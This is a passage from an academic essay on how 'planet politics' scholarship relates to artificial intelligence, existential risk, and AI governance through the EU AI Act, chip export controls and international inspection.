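Katzenstein's most original link is to other species, since he hopes that AI may one day translate between humans and other animals. Researchers have sorted the clicks of sperm whales into 156 patterns. Translation could help the elected proxies that Burke and Fishel propose. If biologists learned which calls meant distress, a proxy for the ocean would have better evidence about the effects of ship noise. But translating the calls wouldn't reveal whether whales would support a shipping treaty, and people would still have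 to decide how much the whales' distress should count.

### When the cure is also dangerous

Albert (2020), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, starts from a dispute over whether an economy can keep growing while the total damage it does to nature shrinks. Supporters of "degrowth", a planned reduction in the energy and materials that an economy uses, say that this can't happen in time. Albert mostly agrees with them but thinks that they have overlooked AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and 3D printing, which might allow some growth with less damage. He expects a high price:

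1. The new technologies would give small groups far more power to do harm.
2. Governments would then have a strong reason to watch anyone who might misuse them.
3. The same technologies would make that surveillance easier.

Albert therefore recommends "technological deceleration" alongside degrowth and redistribution. A laboratory that edits wheat genes to help the crop survive drought has some of the equipment and skills needed to make a disease more dangerous. A ministry that judged the laboratory only by its effect on farmland would miss this risk.

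The argument applies to some clean technologies much more than to others. Solar panels and batteries have done far more than AI to limit emissions so far, and solar panels can't be used to start an epidemic. Slowing research would also do harm if it delayed a vaccine. Slower research also brings back the free-rider problem, because a country that slows its own research gains little safety if its rivals carry on.

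Albert's later book, *Navigating the Polycrisis* (2024), is about the "polycrisis", a set of crises that make one another worse. It describes an age of "interconnected systemic crises with no clear end in sight". The Great Transition Initiative's notice of the book lists the "economic and existential threat of AI" beside climate change and mass extinction. The University of Bath's review, *Navigating the Polycrisis by Michael J Albert* (2024), explains that he divides the planet's troubles into "socioecological", "violence" and "existential" problems and studies how they interact. *Future of control/The control of the future*, an article that imagines world politics in 2074, similarly refers to "ecological/technological dangers".

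Solar geoengineering shows how one crisis can lead to another. As Katzenstein points out, aircraft would have to keep spraying reflective particles for many years. If they stopped, the warming that the particles had held back would arrive very quickly. Once governments had started spraying, a stable climate would depend on peace between them, because a war that grounded the aircraft or a cyberattack on their control system could cause an ecological disaster.

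### Protecting humanity

Some security scholars would connect these subjects by making humanity what policy protects. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposes a security policy for existential risks that people cause. Ecological security also extends protection beyond the state, but to ecosystems rather than humanity. Sears argues that national security policy could make existential dangers worse. If the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will build a very powerful AI first, each has a reason to cut short its safety tests, which makes everyone less safe.

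In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome the attempt but doubt that governments can protect humanity in the way they protect states. They ask who would decide what humanity is and what it needs. Powerful people have claimed to act for "humanity" and "civilisation" before, often against people they did not count as fully human. Corry had already criticised the manifesto for leaving out the fact that people live in many separate societies. He and Hobson apply the same point here, and expect a "global security elite" to speak for everyone while serving the states that are already strong.

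Hobson and Corry also warn against treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border. A risk is a condition that might lead to harm later. The world is full of risks, and if each one justified emergency powers, the emergency would never end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which they think leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance". Bostrom imagined a technology so destructive and easy to use that almost anyone could wreck civilisation, and argued that only intensive policing and much stronger global governance could then keep people safe. He also discussed how such powers might help a tyrant, so the article is less of a recommendation than Hobson and Corry suggest.

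Their question about who decides is a strong one, and AI makes it more pressing. An American official can argue that the United States protects humanity by staying ahead of China, and a Chinese official can make the same claim for China. But this doesn't show that humanity is the wrong thing to protect. If a disaster would kill people everywhere, "humanity" describes the victims accurately, even if it hides who was responsible. Treating the dangers of AI as risks rather than threats may also answer the fear of permanent emergency. Governments deal with the risk of air crashes through licences, inspections and investigations, all under ordinary law, and they could deal with much of the risk from AI in the same way.

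### Machines as part of the planet

In *Planetary Sapience*, Bratton presents computing mainly as a way for the Earth to know itself. Satellites, sensors, cables and data centres now surround the planet like a "smart exoskeleton", and people use them to find out how old the Earth is and whether it is warming. Bratton concludes that we know about climate change because of computing on this scale. He wants people to go on to deliberate "planetary-scale terraforming", or reshaping of the Earth. In the manifesto, Burke and colleagues dismiss terraforming as an attempt to escape our dependence on the Earth. Blake and Gilman, however, borrowed the term "planetary sapience" for the scientific knowledge that would guide their expert agencies.

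The claim about climate science is mostly right. Calculating the Earth's average temperature, or testing what would change it, takes many instruments and computers. But Svante Arrhenius worked out by hand in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and in 1958 Charles Keeling began measuring its rise with a single instrument on a Hawaiian volcano. Noema's *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness* contrasts Bratton, who thinks technology revealed the planet as a connected whole, with the anthropologist Tobias Rees, who thinks technology helped create the planetary condition.

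Bratton goes further in his later work. *Accept All Cookies*, the Berggruen Institute's description of one of his books, quotes the line "Intelligence is something that a planet does." This is a harmless reminder that minds evolved on the Earth, but it is much less helpful when something goes wrong and a court needs someone to question. Companies own most of the data centres and decide what to build in them. Katzenstein quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who says that to understand AI "we need to see the structures of power it serves".

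Planet politics has a similar difficulty because it asks people to stop treating humans as the only political agents, and a chatbot counts as an "actant" in Burke's sense as easily as a virus does. In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Katzenstein thinks Lemoine may have been wrong but expects AI to make people more willing to see humans as one kind of being among many. An AI company might welcome that change if it led people to blame the software instead of the company. A forest has a better claim to representation than today's chatbots do, because it can clearly thrive or decline.

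### Why the subjects stayed apart

Writers on planet politics have paid little attention to AI, partly because the idea of the planetary came from Earth science. One of the nine planetary boundaries, novel entities, covers plastics, radioactive material from nuclear weapons and genetically modified organisms, but software does not spread through soil and water. In Chakrabarty's terms, AI belongs mostly to the "globe" that people have joined together, and affects the "planet" through the mines and power stations that supply it. Earth scientists therefore have a good reason to leave AI out, but the reason is weaker for IR scholars because their case against states depends heavily on how states bargain.

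Suspicion of talk about extinction may also have contributed to the neglect of AI. Mitchell and Chaudhury aimed their criticism of apocalyptic visions partly at the researchers who worry most about AI, and Fishel's dislike of a "survivalist" outlook suggests a similar suspicion. But this can't explain why the manifesto left AI out, because Burke and colleagues repeatedly warned of extinction.

Researchers on existential risk and writers on planet politics also tend to come from different intellectual traditions. Hobson and Corry trace the study of existential risk to rationalist and positivist traditions, and say that it has engaged little with sociology, social theory or critical work on security. Rich individuals and philanthropic foundations have funded much of it. Many writers on planet politics come from the critical traditions that this field has neglected. The two groups are not entirely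 separate, however. Albert's article on decoupling and Sears's on existential security appeared one after the other in a 2020 issue of the journal *Global Policy*, and Hobson worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

Katzenstein offers a broader explanation for why IR scholars have neglected extinction since the Cold War, which is that they picture the world as a set of separate, self-contained states. Only one of about 6,000 presentations at the International Studies Association's 2015 meeting had "Anthropocene" in its title. But scholars with this picture of the world wrote about nuclear war for decades, because states owned the bombs. If AI becomes mainly a contest between states, state-centred scholars should find it easy to notice.

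### Few makers and many borders

How well the case for planet politics applies to AI depends on which features of the ecological crisis the technology shares.

| | Carbon dioxide | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | Companies and households in every country | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| How harm crosses borders | Through air and sea | Through networks and copied files |
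| What inspectors can measure | Emissions and concentrations | Computing power and, less reliably, behaviour in tests |
| Why a state may refuse limits | Cost, and fear of free riders | Fear that a rival will gain a military or economic lead |
| What remains after production stops | Much of the gas, for centuries | Any copies that people have kept |

The argument about rivalry applies very well to AI. Skidelsky (2025) says in *Speech on the Book Launch of David Howell’s The Coming Anarchy* that in a new cold war AI research becomes part of the arms race, and that defence and intelligence services will be a key source of its funding in Britain and Europe. This makes restraint harder than with coal. A country that closes its coal power stations before its neighbours do may pay more for electricity for a while, but one that stops developing AI may fear losing a war. Realists have long studied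 arms races, so their theories are more useful for AI than for soil or coral.

On the other hand, governments can find the people responsible for AI much more easily. The most advanced chips come largely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In this respect AI is more like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer than like coal, although it has no harmless substitute. Control becomes harder once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

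The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses this concentration. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threshold is a little like the 350 ppm boundary for carbon dioxide, a measurable number that stands for a danger, but it is a cruder guide because better methods let companies train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

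Burke and Fishel could fairly call the Act another example of authority above the state, since the Commission can use these powers without asking any national government. But governments created that authority, and they excluded from the Act any AI that is solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrain the arms race that Skidelsky describes.

The United States has used its influence over the chip supply to stay ahead. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow China's military development. The policy suggests that one determined government can have influence far beyond its borders. But it also supports Sears's warning about national security, because it gives China a reason to build its own chips and to distrust any American proposal that both countries slow down.

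Global governance of AI so far consists of little more than advice. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a panel of 40 experts that would assess the risks and benefits of AI but have no power to make rules. The Earth System Council proposed by Burke and colleagues would not help much, since representatives of the Amazon and the Arctic would have no special knowledge of AI. They also wanted binding decisions by majority vote, which would be more useful, but the United States and China would have to accept them first.

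The two governments might agree sooner to inspect each other's data centres, much as international inspectors already check nuclear material. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. But a finished model is a file, which a spy could carry out on a few disks.
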